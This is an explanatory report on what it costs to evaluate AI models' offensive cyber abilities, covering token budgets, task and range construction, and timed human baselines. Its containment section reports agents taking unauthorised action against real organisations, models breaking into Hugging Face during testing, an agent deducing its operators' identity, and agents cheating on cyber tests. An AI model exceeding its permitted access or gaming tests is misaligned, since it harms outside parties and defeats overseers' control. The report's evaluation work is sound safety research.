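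Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* uses two hard challenges to introduce cost per success. The first required exploiting a misused encryption scheme, and a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost $224. The second required moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw. The model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that challenges like these are practically solved, because many criminals could afford to keep trying. It accepts that the measure is less useful when a failed attempt would alert the target.

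The prices are rough estimates because there were so few successes. Irregular does not give the number of attempts, but one success in 24 would produce the 4.16% success rate. If that was the sample, the 95% interval for cost per success runs from about $200 to $5,400.

The cost per success depends on the spending limit for each attempt. If the limit is too low, almost no attempts succeed, so each success is very expensive. As the limit rises, successes become more common and the cost per success falls. Eventually that cost rises again, because most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. In Irregular's second challenge, for example, successful attempts cost $7.15 on average, while the average across all attempts was $40.18.

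AISI and Irregular found this U shape on subsets of their difficult challenges. AISI suggests setting the budget at the bottom of the U, where a success is cheapest. The trouble is that the cheapest point can come long before a model has shown what it can do. Take a hypothetical task on which a model starts to succeed at 1 million tokens and gains five percentage points with each doubling. At 85 cents per million tokens, and ignoring the savings when successful attempts stop early, the costs are:

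| Token budget | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $1.70 | $34 |
| 4 million | 10% | $3.40 | $34 |
| 8 million | 15% | $6.80 | $45 |
| 16 million | 20% | $13.60 | $68 |
| 32 million | 25% | $27.20 | $109 |
| 64 million | 30% | $54.40 | $181 |

The cost per success is lowest, at about $32, with a budget of 2.7 million tokens. On any logarithmic curve like this one, the minimum is at *e* (about 2.7) times the budget at which successes begin. An evaluator who stopped at 2.7 million tokens would report a 7% success rate for a model that reaches 30% with more tokens.

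Cost per success is therefore a good estimate of what an attack would cost someone who can keep trying, but a poor guide to the most a model can do. To measure that, AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets", which involve raising the limit until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks. This costs more, and a limit of 50 million tokens may already be too low for AISI's own CTFs.

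### Ways to pay less

AISI is also trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, though it lists as an open question whether this can work. Other researchers have tested ways to shorten attempts or run fewer of them, mostly outside cyber security.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, predict an agent's further progress and stop when the expected gain is not worth its cost. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, stop an attempt once its outcome looks nearly certain. Luo and colleagues use a model's results so far to choose its next task. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved.

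| Method | Tested on | Saving | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Research and engineering tasks | About a third of the running time | Scores 2.4% to 3.3% lower |
| Shi and colleagues | Software, command-line and tool-use tasks | 13% to 26% of steps | Predictions correct 89% to 97% of the time |
| Luo and colleagues | Finding and repairing security flaws | 140 tasks, against 181 chosen at random | Same error in estimated ability |
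| Ndzomga | Seven agent benchmarks | 44% to 70% of tasks | Rankings mostly hold, absolute scores do not |

Forecasts have so far extended only a little way beyond the data. Zheng and colleagues used results from the first 60% of the budget on one benchmark, and the first 8 of 12 hours on the other, to predict the rest. Their average error was 2.31 points on a 100-point scale, not much better than the 3.10 points from assuming that scores would stop rising. AISI would need to predict across a much larger gap, such as the twentyfold increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Zheng and colleagues' tasks also award partial scores, which the forecast can use. A range has many scored steps, so it is a more promising target for forecasting than a CTF.

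Early stopping has a different weakness, which is that it could end attempts that would have succeeded later. Shi and colleagues trained their predictor on complete attempts by other agents, from which it learned signs of failure such as repeating the same edit after the same error message. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repair tasks, it stopped about 35% of attempts and changed agents' scores by an average of only 1.1 percentage points. But AISI found late recoveries in newer models on cyber tasks. A predictor trained on older models could stop an agent at 10 million tokens when it would have found the flag at 40 million.

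Luo and colleagues and Ndzomga both draw on item response theory, which test designers developed for exams. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model solves a task is:

> *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and α is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. For a given α, a result gives the most information about ability when *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at *p* = 50%, and little when the model is almost certain to solve or fail the task.

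To use this formula, an evaluator must already know how difficult each task is. Luo and colleagues ran six models on all 353 of their tasks before testing the method on three other models. Ndzomga estimates that 5 to 10 full runs are enough to start, and about 15 are enough for stable results. A sudden jump in ability can also make the chosen tasks too easy, so that the evaluator has to run the full set again.

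Choosing medium-difficulty tasks also works poorly for safety testing. It preserves rankings largely by dropping the hardest tasks, which add more noise than information when nearly every agent fails them. A government institute may care less about ranking two models than about whether either can carry out a serious attack, and it needs the hardest tasks to find that out.

Evaluators also can't assume that a new model will solve everything an older one did. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Evaluators who skipped the easy tasks would miss these failures.

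Another idea is to replace one long attempt with several short ones, which would also provide more repeats. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On the three benchmarks most like hands-on tests, where the agent works in a persistent environment, this raised the success rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points, and the newest models gained least. They did not try it on cyber tasks, but it would fail on The Last Ones because ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all stop short of the 30 million that the fastest successful agents needed.

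The savings are therefore modest compared with those for static question sets. The best reported reduction for agent tests is about 3.5-fold. If an evaluator combined it with a 26% cut in steps and got the full benefit of both, the $170,000 test would still cost about $36,000. No one has shown that these savings would hold for long cyber tasks.

### Cheaper tokens against longer tasks

Falling prices could do more than any of these methods. GLM-5.2, for example, roughly matched the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones at a little over half the price. Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same work. McFadyen and colleagues found that they used fewer output tokens to solve AISI's CTF tasks, with a larger effect than on the other benchmarks. But output is a small part of an agent's total tokens, and newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

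The tasks that challenge the best models are getting longer. If the frontier horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026 for the 2.5-million-token budget, it grows almost sixfold in a year. With *k* between 0.7 and 1.0, a test long enough to challenge the best models then needs roughly 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens per attempt each year, and the cost per attempt stays level only if the price per token falls by the same factor. If the horizon doubles every 45 days, as in the recent trend at 50 million tokens, the factor is between about 50 and 280. That trend covers only about a year of models and few long tasks, so it may not last.

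Prices have fallen fastest for abilities that are no longer new. At its developer's advertised price, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 2% as much as Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the narrow tasks that both solved every time. This helps evaluators who want to repeat an old test on a cheaper model, but measuring what the newest model can do means paying that model's price. At the $79 projected for a range attempt with Claude Fable 5.2, the 20 long tasks in the example would still cost about $158,000.

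## Construction records: what it takes to build tasks and ranges

The $158,000 in that example pays only for tokens. The 20 tasks also have to be built, and no provider meters that work. The evidence on building tasks and ranges comes from hours reported in research papers, a few quoted prices, and the dates when models first beat each range. It suggests that a good attack task takes up to several days of skilled work and a good range takes months, though a model beat AISI's hardest range the first time that range was tested.

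### Making one task

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. The team built 120 tasks from 40 real flaws in 25 open-source systems. Someone had already earned a bug bounty for each flaw, a reward for reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for the software. Each flaw became three tasks: find it, exploit it given the bounty report, and repair it.

One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Its code let a user delete another organisation's project because it didn't check who owned the project. The team chose flaws like this one because an organisation had confirmed and paid for them, at prices from $10 to $30,485. It also preferred recent flaws, which a model is less likely to have read about in training. About 85% of the chosen flaws became public in 2024 or 2025.

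Next, the team had to get the vulnerable software running. It copied a version of Lunary's code that still had the flaw, then wrote scripts to start a web server and a database, create the tables and fill them with data.

Someone then had to write a working attack. A bounty report gives steps for reproducing the flaw, but they are often incomplete, and steps that work by hand still have to be turned into a script. A script can work on its author's machine and fail in the agent's environment, so the team tested each one automatically. The finished attack serves as the reference solution.

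The success check took several pieces of code. For Lunary, one script checks the database to see whether the other user's project has been deleted. The team also needed a repaired version of the software, even for the attack tasks, and wrote the repair itself if the bounty came without one. An exploit counts only if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one, which shows that the agent used the intended flaw rather than another one. Further checks confirm that the server still responds, the data are intact and users can still log in, so that an agent can't pass a repair task by breaking the software.

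These extra checks can be flaky, passing on one run and failing on the next although nothing has changed. A slow database can be enough to cause this. The team ran each check several times and fixed or removed the unreliable ones, because their random failures would otherwise look like failures by the agent.

The researchers also reviewed each other's code at every step and read through the agents' runs. They note that other cyber benchmarks have included unsolvable tasks, and that the software hosting a task has sometimes added unintended vulnerabilities. Agents may find these vulnerabilities before the evaluator does. In July 2026, AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

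### How many hours a task takes

Zhang and colleagues report that adding a system or a task takes up to tens of hours, but give no total. If each of the 25 systems and 40 flaws took 20 hours, the benchmark took 1,300 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $130,000, or a little over $1,000 for each of the 120 tasks.

The token costs Zhang and colleagues list for testing their eight agents add up to about $2,200, if each figure is a total for 40 tasks, as the limits on the custom agents imply. On these assumptions, building the benchmark cost about 60 times as much as the first round of testing.

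BountyBench has 33 authors, all but one of them at Stanford University, and received funding from Open Philanthropy. A large academic team can divide the work among many people, some of whom may be working more for a publication than for a wage, whereas a commercial evaluator would have to pay for every hour.

CVE-Bench uses publicly catalogued flaws in web applications. Verification alone took 5 to 24 hours per task, according to Zhang and colleagues. FrontierCode, a non-security software test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Each task took more than 40 hours of maintainers' effort, which shows how much time people who know a codebase well can spend on one realistic task.

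At 20 to 40 hours per task, a suite of 96 narrow tasks, the size of AISI's, would take 1,920 to 3,840 hours to build. That is roughly one to two years of full-time work for one person, excluding the work of timing experts on the finished tasks. AISI wrote in November 2024 that its test suites had taken thousands of hours to build, but that figure also covers chemistry, biology and other fields.

In 20 hours, by contrast, reviewers working at the pace of *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* could check and correct 300 static questions.

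### Buying unpublished flaws

BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities that are already public. To test whether a model can find a serious unpublished one, the evaluator needs a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator, has looked into buying zero-days, or unpublished flaws. A client asked it for a "hard mode" version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious zero-days. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, puts the price of one at $50,000 to $100,000 and expects to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

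At those prices, the flaws for 20 tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 6 to 13 times the $158,000 token bill. Those prices are one executive's estimate for the kind of flaw that attackers want, and they include payment for keeping the flaw secret. A bug bounty pays the finder to tell the software's maker, which helps explain why the largest award in BountyBench was only $30,485.

The money buys a target whose solution cannot have appeared in any model's training data. The evaluator still has to build a running system around the flaw and write the checks. The purchase can also suddenly lose its value if the software's maker finds and fixes the flaw. If the evaluator keeps the flaw secret to protect the test, the software's users remain exposed in the meantime.

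Very recent public vulnerabilities are a cheaper substitute. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, so the test no longer distinguishes between the best models. On a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, the same model scores 39.0%. Some of the gap may exist because the older vulnerabilities could have been in the training data, and some because the new ones are harder.

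Agents in BountyBench found flaws worth $9,700 in bounties without being told what to look for. Of that, $7,920 came from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, so memorization does not explain all of the agents' success.

A test built from recent flaws has to be rebuilt regularly. Replacing 40 flaws every three months, at 20 hours each, would take 3,200 hours a year, or nearly two full-time jobs. At $100 an hour, that would cost $320,000, about as much as three to six zero-days.

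### Generating tasks automatically

Luo and colleagues had AI agents write the tasks for SecProbe, which tests whether agents can find and repair flaws. They put the model fees at about $0.64 per task, or roughly $226 for all 353. A task that took an expert 20 hours to write at $100 an hour would cost $2,000, about 3,000 times as much.

Five agents share the work, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The first reads online about a class of vulnerability, and the second designs an application where it could plausibly occur. The third plans the tests. The fourth writes the program, plants the flaws and checks that everything runs, and the fifth reviews the result.

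The reviewer's opinion is only advisory. A fixed program decides whether to accept the task, and it applies strict rules:

- The secure reference version has to score exactly 100 out of 100 on the hidden tests.
- The vulnerable version has to work normally and score between 15 and 75.
- When the program weakens the reference version in ways listed in advance, the tests have to notice each time and give a score of 80 or less.
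- The whole task has to build and grade correctly again in a clean container.

The system sends a failing task back for repair up to ten times, then discards it if it still fails. The agents may not weaken the tests to make a task pass. This process automates much of what Zhang and colleagues did by hand, including writing the reference solution and looking for unreliable checks. The agents plant their own flaws, so nobody has to choose a real one.

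The 64 cents do not cover the researchers' time in building the system, the expert review of its output, or the model runs needed to find out how hard each task is. Luo and colleagues budgeted for 18 attempts per task at about 79 cents each, which comes to about $14, or 22 times the cost of generating the task.

The best model fully repaired only 28% of the tasks. Each task contains three to seven flaws, with an average of 3.6, and the agent must repair all of them to pass. At that average, an agent that independently repaired each flaw 70% of the time would pass only about 27% of the tasks. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from having to be thorough, rather than from any single flaw being hard to find. The partial scores also fit this explanation, since they averaged 44.5 before any repair and reached 76.4 with the best combination of model and scaffold.

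Experts judged 92% of the tasks they reviewed good enough to include. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5, and realism scored lowest, at 4.1. Experts also examined 100 repairs that had passed the tests and judged 8 incomplete, so the tests are slightly too lenient. That error rate matters little for ranking models, but it would matter in a test meant to show whether a model can do something dangerous.

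The generated projects are also small, with a median of 1,009 lines of code in 28 files. SecProbe tests only repair, so the 64-cent price does not yet apply to attack tests. Generated tasks are a cheap way to cover many kinds of flaw (151 in SecProbe) and to replace tasks that have become too easy, but they can't show whether a model would find a serious flaw in mature software that experts have already searched.

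Automation could still make tasks based on real flaws cheaper to build. Zhang and colleagues point out that writing an exploit and a repair is the same work they tested their agents on. The best agents in 2025 exploited 67.5% of the flaws and repaired 90%, with up to three attempts at each. If newer models can do most of this work, the main remaining cost is paying an expert to check that the task is valid.

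### Building a range

Building a range takes skills that few task writers have. Ghanem says a range needs firewalls between sections of the network, machines with different operating systems, security monitoring that behaves as it would in a real company, and a way to measure the attack's effects. For an industrial target, the builders may also have to imitate the controllers that run the machinery. Ghanem says good ranges are scarce because people who can build them are busy defending real networks.

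AISI looked at existing ranges and found them a poor fit. Most ranges on the market are built to train people, and each teaches a particular technique and leaves the trainee few ways to go wrong. A real attacker has to explore, and can spend hours on a route that leads nowhere.

Ghanem also doubts that software can generate a good range by combining ready-made weaknesses. In a real company, a document on one machine may describe the layout of another part of the network, and an attacker has to connect the two. Such clues are hard to create unless someone designs the network as a whole.

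AISI has built its recent ranges with outside help. Zero Energy, its hardest so far, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

AISI's Zero Energy range follows many recommended security practices. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one has no deliberately planted route. In effect, this let AISI test models on unknown weaknesses without buying any.

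The disadvantage of this design is that it has no planned solution to prove the range can be beaten. If every model had failed, the cause could have been weak models or a network with no way in. Five months of work also failed to catch a setup error that gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Evaluators without such a team can hire one. SpecterOps offers governments and AI developers dozens of ready-made scenarios and guarantees its hosting by contract. It can also run several copies of a range at once, which helps when time is short. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026, before the model's release. Based on the median time, the 12 runs took roughly 185 hours in total, so AISI must have run at least two copies in parallel.

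SpecterOps lists no prices and asks customers to get in touch. AISI has said how long Zero Energy took to build, but not what it cost or how many people worked on it. No comparable range seems to have a public price.

The free alternative is AgentCyberRange, an open collection of eight ranges with 156 internal hosts, or about 20 per range. An evaluator that uses it avoids design costs but still pays for hosting and maintenance. As with public CTFs, solutions may end up online, where later models could learn them.

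Most of the money spent on a range probably goes to the people who design it and keep it working, rather than to hosting. At Anthropic's container rate of five cents per machine-hour, 20 machines would cost about $15 for a 15-hour run. Full virtual machines cost more, especially with Windows licences, but even at ten times that rate a run would cost about $150.

### How long a range lasts

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI published its first results from the range in early 2026, after testing seven models across this range and one other. Mythos Preview completed it in April, and at least five models had done so by late July.

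Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported its first tests of models on the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports.

This is expensive because the building cost is then spread over only a few models. Suppose four people worked on the range for five months, at $15,000 per person per month including overheads. The fixed cost would be $300,000. Suppose also that the repeated cost is $5,000, slightly more than the token cost of GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs at the reported median of $429 per run.

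| Models usefully tested | Building cost per model | Total cost per model | Share spent on building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100,000 | $105,000 | 95% |
| 9 | $33,333 | $38,333 | 87% |
| 30 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 67% |

AISI has reported results for three models on Zero Energy, and its published chart for The Last Ones shows nine. With only three models, even free tokens would reduce Zero Energy's total cost by less than 5%. AISI would have to test 60 models on that range before the building cost per model fell to the cost of each model's runs.

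A short life also forces an evaluator to build several ranges at once. To have a new range ready each time models solve the old one, the number of teams it needs is:

> teams = building time ÷ useful life

If a range takes five months to build and lasts five months, one team can build each replacement in time. If each range lasts only one month, the evaluator needs five teams and, at $300,000 per range, would spend $3.6 million a year on construction. An organisation that can afford one range may not be able to afford a steady supply.

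Commercial evaluators face the same problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on two groups of single-skill challenges. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already scored 94% on the network attack group and 85% on the vulnerability research group.

Zero Energy may be less wasteful than it looks, because AISI expects to use it on models from other developers. It can also still measure speed. Both Astra models had perfect scores, so their success rates are indistinguishable, and 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true rate as low as 76%. But their median times were clearly different, at 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

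Evaluators may also be able to make an old range harder for less than a new one would cost. Thesis9 points out that Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, and adding one would turn the same network into a new test. Evading detection still seems hard for models. GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

### Containment

Until 2026, containment seemed mainly a technical cost, for isolated machines and the staff to maintain them. AISI nevertheless let agents use the open internet in its cyber tests and disabled some of the models' safety filters, to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in 2026 in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

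CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents had used internet access that the test gave them, and AISI stressed that they had not escaped from their isolated environment. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and began tightening limits on internet access, adding live monitoring of agents and changing its test methods. An October update described security changes already made and others still to come.

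Developers have had similar trouble. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. This counts against a leading developer's suggestion to Canal that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities. That would save the evaluator the price of zero-days, but the targets would be other people's systems.

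Each safeguard adds to the cost. Without open internet access, agents can't download the software and documentation they would normally use, so the evaluator has to provide local copies or accept that the test may understate what the model can do. Isolation also has to limit what agents can learn, not just what they can reach. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which an agent inside a sealed environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite countermeasures.

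Live monitoring could add the most to the cost. GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs on Zero Energy lasted roughly 470 hours in total. Paying a person $100 an hour to watch each one would cost $47,000, about ten times the price of the tokens. One person could watch several runs at once, and a second model could do most of the reading. In Dawson and Wood's stealth tests, three judge models added 22% to the cost of the agents. But those judges graded finished attempts. A live monitor has to recognise a harmful action in time to stop it, and someone has to be on call to respond to its alarms.

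## Timed human studies: what expert baselines cost

A timed human baseline lets an evaluator report how long an expert needs for a task that a model solved, as well as the fact that the model solved it. The evaluator pays experts for every hour they work, so longer tasks make baselines more expensive. Wages for ten 20-hour tasks come to roughly $96,000.

### How an evaluator collects a baseline

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented method, which METR developed for its time horizons. METR's 170 tasks cover software, machine learning and some cyber security. Cyber evaluators, including Lyptus Research, have since copied the method. Lyptus worked with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

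The first step is recruitment. METR asked for skill rather than credentials in its job advert, *Contractor Software Engineers*, and paid applicants to complete a sample task of between 15 minutes and eight hours. The people it hired had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

Each person then works on a task in the same environment as the AI agent. They may search the internet and pause the timer for breaks, but they may not use language models. METR records their screens and audio so reviewers can check for cheating.

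METR discards failed attempts and attempts with other problems, such as the use of a banned AI tool. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts, or about 1.6 attempts per success. They took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of 10 and 40 hours, the geometric mean is 20 hours and the ordinary average is 25. Across METR's tasks, the ordinary average would be about 25% higher, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026).

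Discarding failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful times for the two tasks look about the same. The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of METR's attempts succeeded.

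One way to account for failed attempts is to divide the time by the success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this for a set of computer-use tasks that 72% of people completed, which multiplied the tasks' estimated length by about 1.4. METR did not apply the correction to its own tasks because many people had failed for reasons that would not affect a model, such as boredom or lack of the right expertise. Its pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move to a task where they expected to earn more.

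The result also depends on whom the evaluator hires. On a few real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. For most attack tasks, the contractor is probably the fairer comparison, since an intruder usually starts without knowing the network.

### What METR paid

METR advertised pay of $100 an hour plus two bonuses based on the average time people took to finish the task. Everyone who succeeded received $50 for each hour of that average, and the fastest person received another $100 for each hour of it. On a task with a ten-hour average, the fastest person would earn $1,500 in bonuses on top of hourly pay.

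Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours of human attempts. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $253,000 before bonuses. The actual bill may have been lower, because METR had raised its rate shortly before placing the advert and its own staff timed the shortest tasks. One of the paper's authors, replying to the task contributor's notes, said METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, and more on the equipment for it.

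In Filan's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein gave a looser cost range for the main set of tasks, from tens of thousands of dollars to the low hundreds of thousands. He said that creating the tasks still cost more than timing people on them, but that this could change once tasks take weeks or months.

### Ten 20-hour tasks

METR's figures make it possible to estimate the cost of timing experts on long cyber tasks. Suppose an evaluator wants three successful baselines for each of ten 20-hour tasks:

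> 10 tasks × 3 successes × 1.6 attempts per success × 20 hours = 960 hours
>
> 960 hours × $100 = $96,000

The calculation assumes that failed attempts last the full 20 hours. If people who fail give up halfway, the total falls to 780 hours, or $78,000. But METR's success rate of 62% comes from tasks that were mostly much shorter. If only 40% of attempts at a 20-hour task succeed, and failed attempts last the full 20 hours, the evaluator needs 2.5 attempts per success and the cost rises to $150,000.

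METR's bonuses would add $5,000 per task, bringing the original $96,000 to $146,000. METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled work in a 2026 study, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. At that rate, the 960 hours would cost $144,000 without the bonuses. These totals exclude recruiting people and reviewing the recordings.

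A person's attempt costs far more than a model's. At $100 an hour, 20 hours of work costs $2,000, while AISI paid about $85 for Claude Opus to attempt The Last Ones, a range also estimated to take a person 20 hours. However, the human baseline only has to be paid for once. The next table shows how soon model fees overtake its $96,000 cost, assuming ten attempts at each of the ten tasks.

| Price of one model attempt | Fees per model | Models tested before fees exceed $96,000 |
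|---|---|---|
| $85 (Claude Opus on The Last Ones) | $8,500 | 12 |
| $429 (GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy) | $42,900 | 3 |
| $850 (a billion tokens at the Opus price) | $85,000 | 2 |

At the lowest model fees, the human baseline would cost more than the model runs for most of the tasks' useful life, since models may solve all the tasks before the evaluator has tested twelve models. At the higher fees, the total spent on model runs soon exceeds the cost of the baseline.

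Longer tasks will make baselines more expensive even if models get cheaper to run, because wages don't fall the way token prices do. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so on the same assumptions, three successful baselines for one month-long task would cost about $80,000. Each attempt would also take at least a month, while AISI estimated in February that frontier models' time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months.

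### Fixing the hours instead of the task

An evaluator can control the wage bill by giving everyone the same number of hours and comparing what they achieve. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) did this on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They asked ten security professionals to spend at least ten hours each looking for vulnerabilities, and ran several AI agents on the same network. One was ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models.

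Lin and colleagues scored each vulnerability by its severity and by how hard it was to find and exploit. ARTEMIS with a mix of models had nine valid findings and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. The version that used only GPT-5 beat five of the ten people. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but they counted only the first ten hours, to match the time the people had.

Each professional received a flat $2,000, for a total of $20,000. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $291 in model fees, or $18 an hour, and the mixed version, which performed better, cost $944, or $59 an hour. Lin and colleagues compare these costs with an average US salary for the job of about $125,000 a year, or $60 an hour, which is about what the mixed version cost. But an evaluator hiring people for a study has to pay the rate for short-term work, and $2,000 for ten hours is $200 an hour. At that rate,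 the mixed version cost less than a third as much as a person, and the GPT-5 version about a tenth.

Neither comparison includes the cost of supervision, although a member of the research team watched the agents at all times and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are too few for a precise ranking. The top-ranked professional had also studied the public part of the network before the official start. Most of the 49 vulnerabilities people found were each reported by only one or two participants, so a study with two or three professionals would have been a poor measure of what experts could find.

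Using a real network saved the cost of building a range. But the university repaired the vulnerabilities before publication, so the researchers can't give later models the same test and compare them with the same ten people. They plan to build copies of such environments to make the test repeatable.

RAND ran a timed, randomised trial to test whether AI helps people with little hacking experience. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which AISI commissioned. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds, and they had eight hours to work on three chains of attack steps. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

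On the easiest chain, AI access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5, but the results were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

A trial like this needs many more people than a baseline does, because it has to detect a difference between two groups. If about half the participants complete a task, a study needs around 120 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point difference. RAND had 157 people across both skill levels and both groups, which was too few to settle the question. If each person worked the full eight hours, the trial used 1,256 hours, compared with 960 in the example above.

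The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and its results were also soon out of date. When RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026, it solved each one in under an hour, and the fees totaled less than $20 for all of them. RAND's staff gave it simple instructions that took no real hacking knowledge to write, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

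The group without AI could still serve as a baseline for later models, since its results do not depend on the AI of 2025. But hardly anyone in the group finished the harder chains, so it produced few completion times for them. RAND would have to hire more skilled people to get those times.

### Cheaper substitutes

The cheapest option is to ask experts how long a task would take. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) offered experts $200 for a two-hour workshop and gave them 15 minutes per task. The experts estimated the chance of a successful attack rather than how long a task would take, but the price is a useful guide. At the same pace and rate, three experts could estimate the length of ten tasks for $750, less than 1% of the $96,000 for timed baselines.

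Only about 60% of estimates fall within a factor of three of the measured time, according to a figure cited by Korenblit, a student who reanalysed METR's data. A task estimated at 20 hours could therefore easily take 7 hours or 60. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a threefold error in task length equals more than seven months of AI progress.

Estimates can also be biased upward. METR's estimate for the task contributor's task drew on hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the number was higher. The contributor says they were honest, but notes that METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

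Errors like these have had little effect on METR's overall trend. The contributor repeated the analysis without the estimated tasks and got almost the same result. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors hardly change the slope. The models of early 2025 also failed most of the long tasks, so it made little difference whether a task took a person 10 hours or 18. Models now solve such tasks, so the errors matter more. METR has warned that if its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

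Public competitions provide free baselines based on measured times. Cybench, for example, includes first-solve times, which show how long the fastest team took on each task and range from a few minutes to about 24 hours. These times are good for ranking tasks by difficulty, and Murray and colleagues note that models rarely solve a task with a long first-solve time without also solving those with shorter ones.

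A first-solve time usually understates an expert's working time, though, because it is the best result among many teams, and a team may have several people working at once. Suppose solving times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as METR's roughly do, and one standard deviation is a factor of two. The fastest of 100 teams would then finish nearly six times as quickly as the typical team. Using that time would make the task, and the model that solved it, look much less impressive.

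Data on ordinary players avoid this problem. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) used records from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. More than 8,000 teams had registered for one of its events, and nearly 4,000 solved at least one challenge. For each challenge, the company calculates the median time between a player first opening it and submitting the correct answer.

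These times are biased in both directions. The clock keeps running while a player sleeps or works on another challenge, which makes tasks look longer. The times leave out players who never solve a challenge, which makes hard tasks look shorter. Players range from beginners to professionals, so Petrov and Volkov had to decide which teams to treat as experts. Their estimates changed with that choice but stayed within the same order of magnitude.

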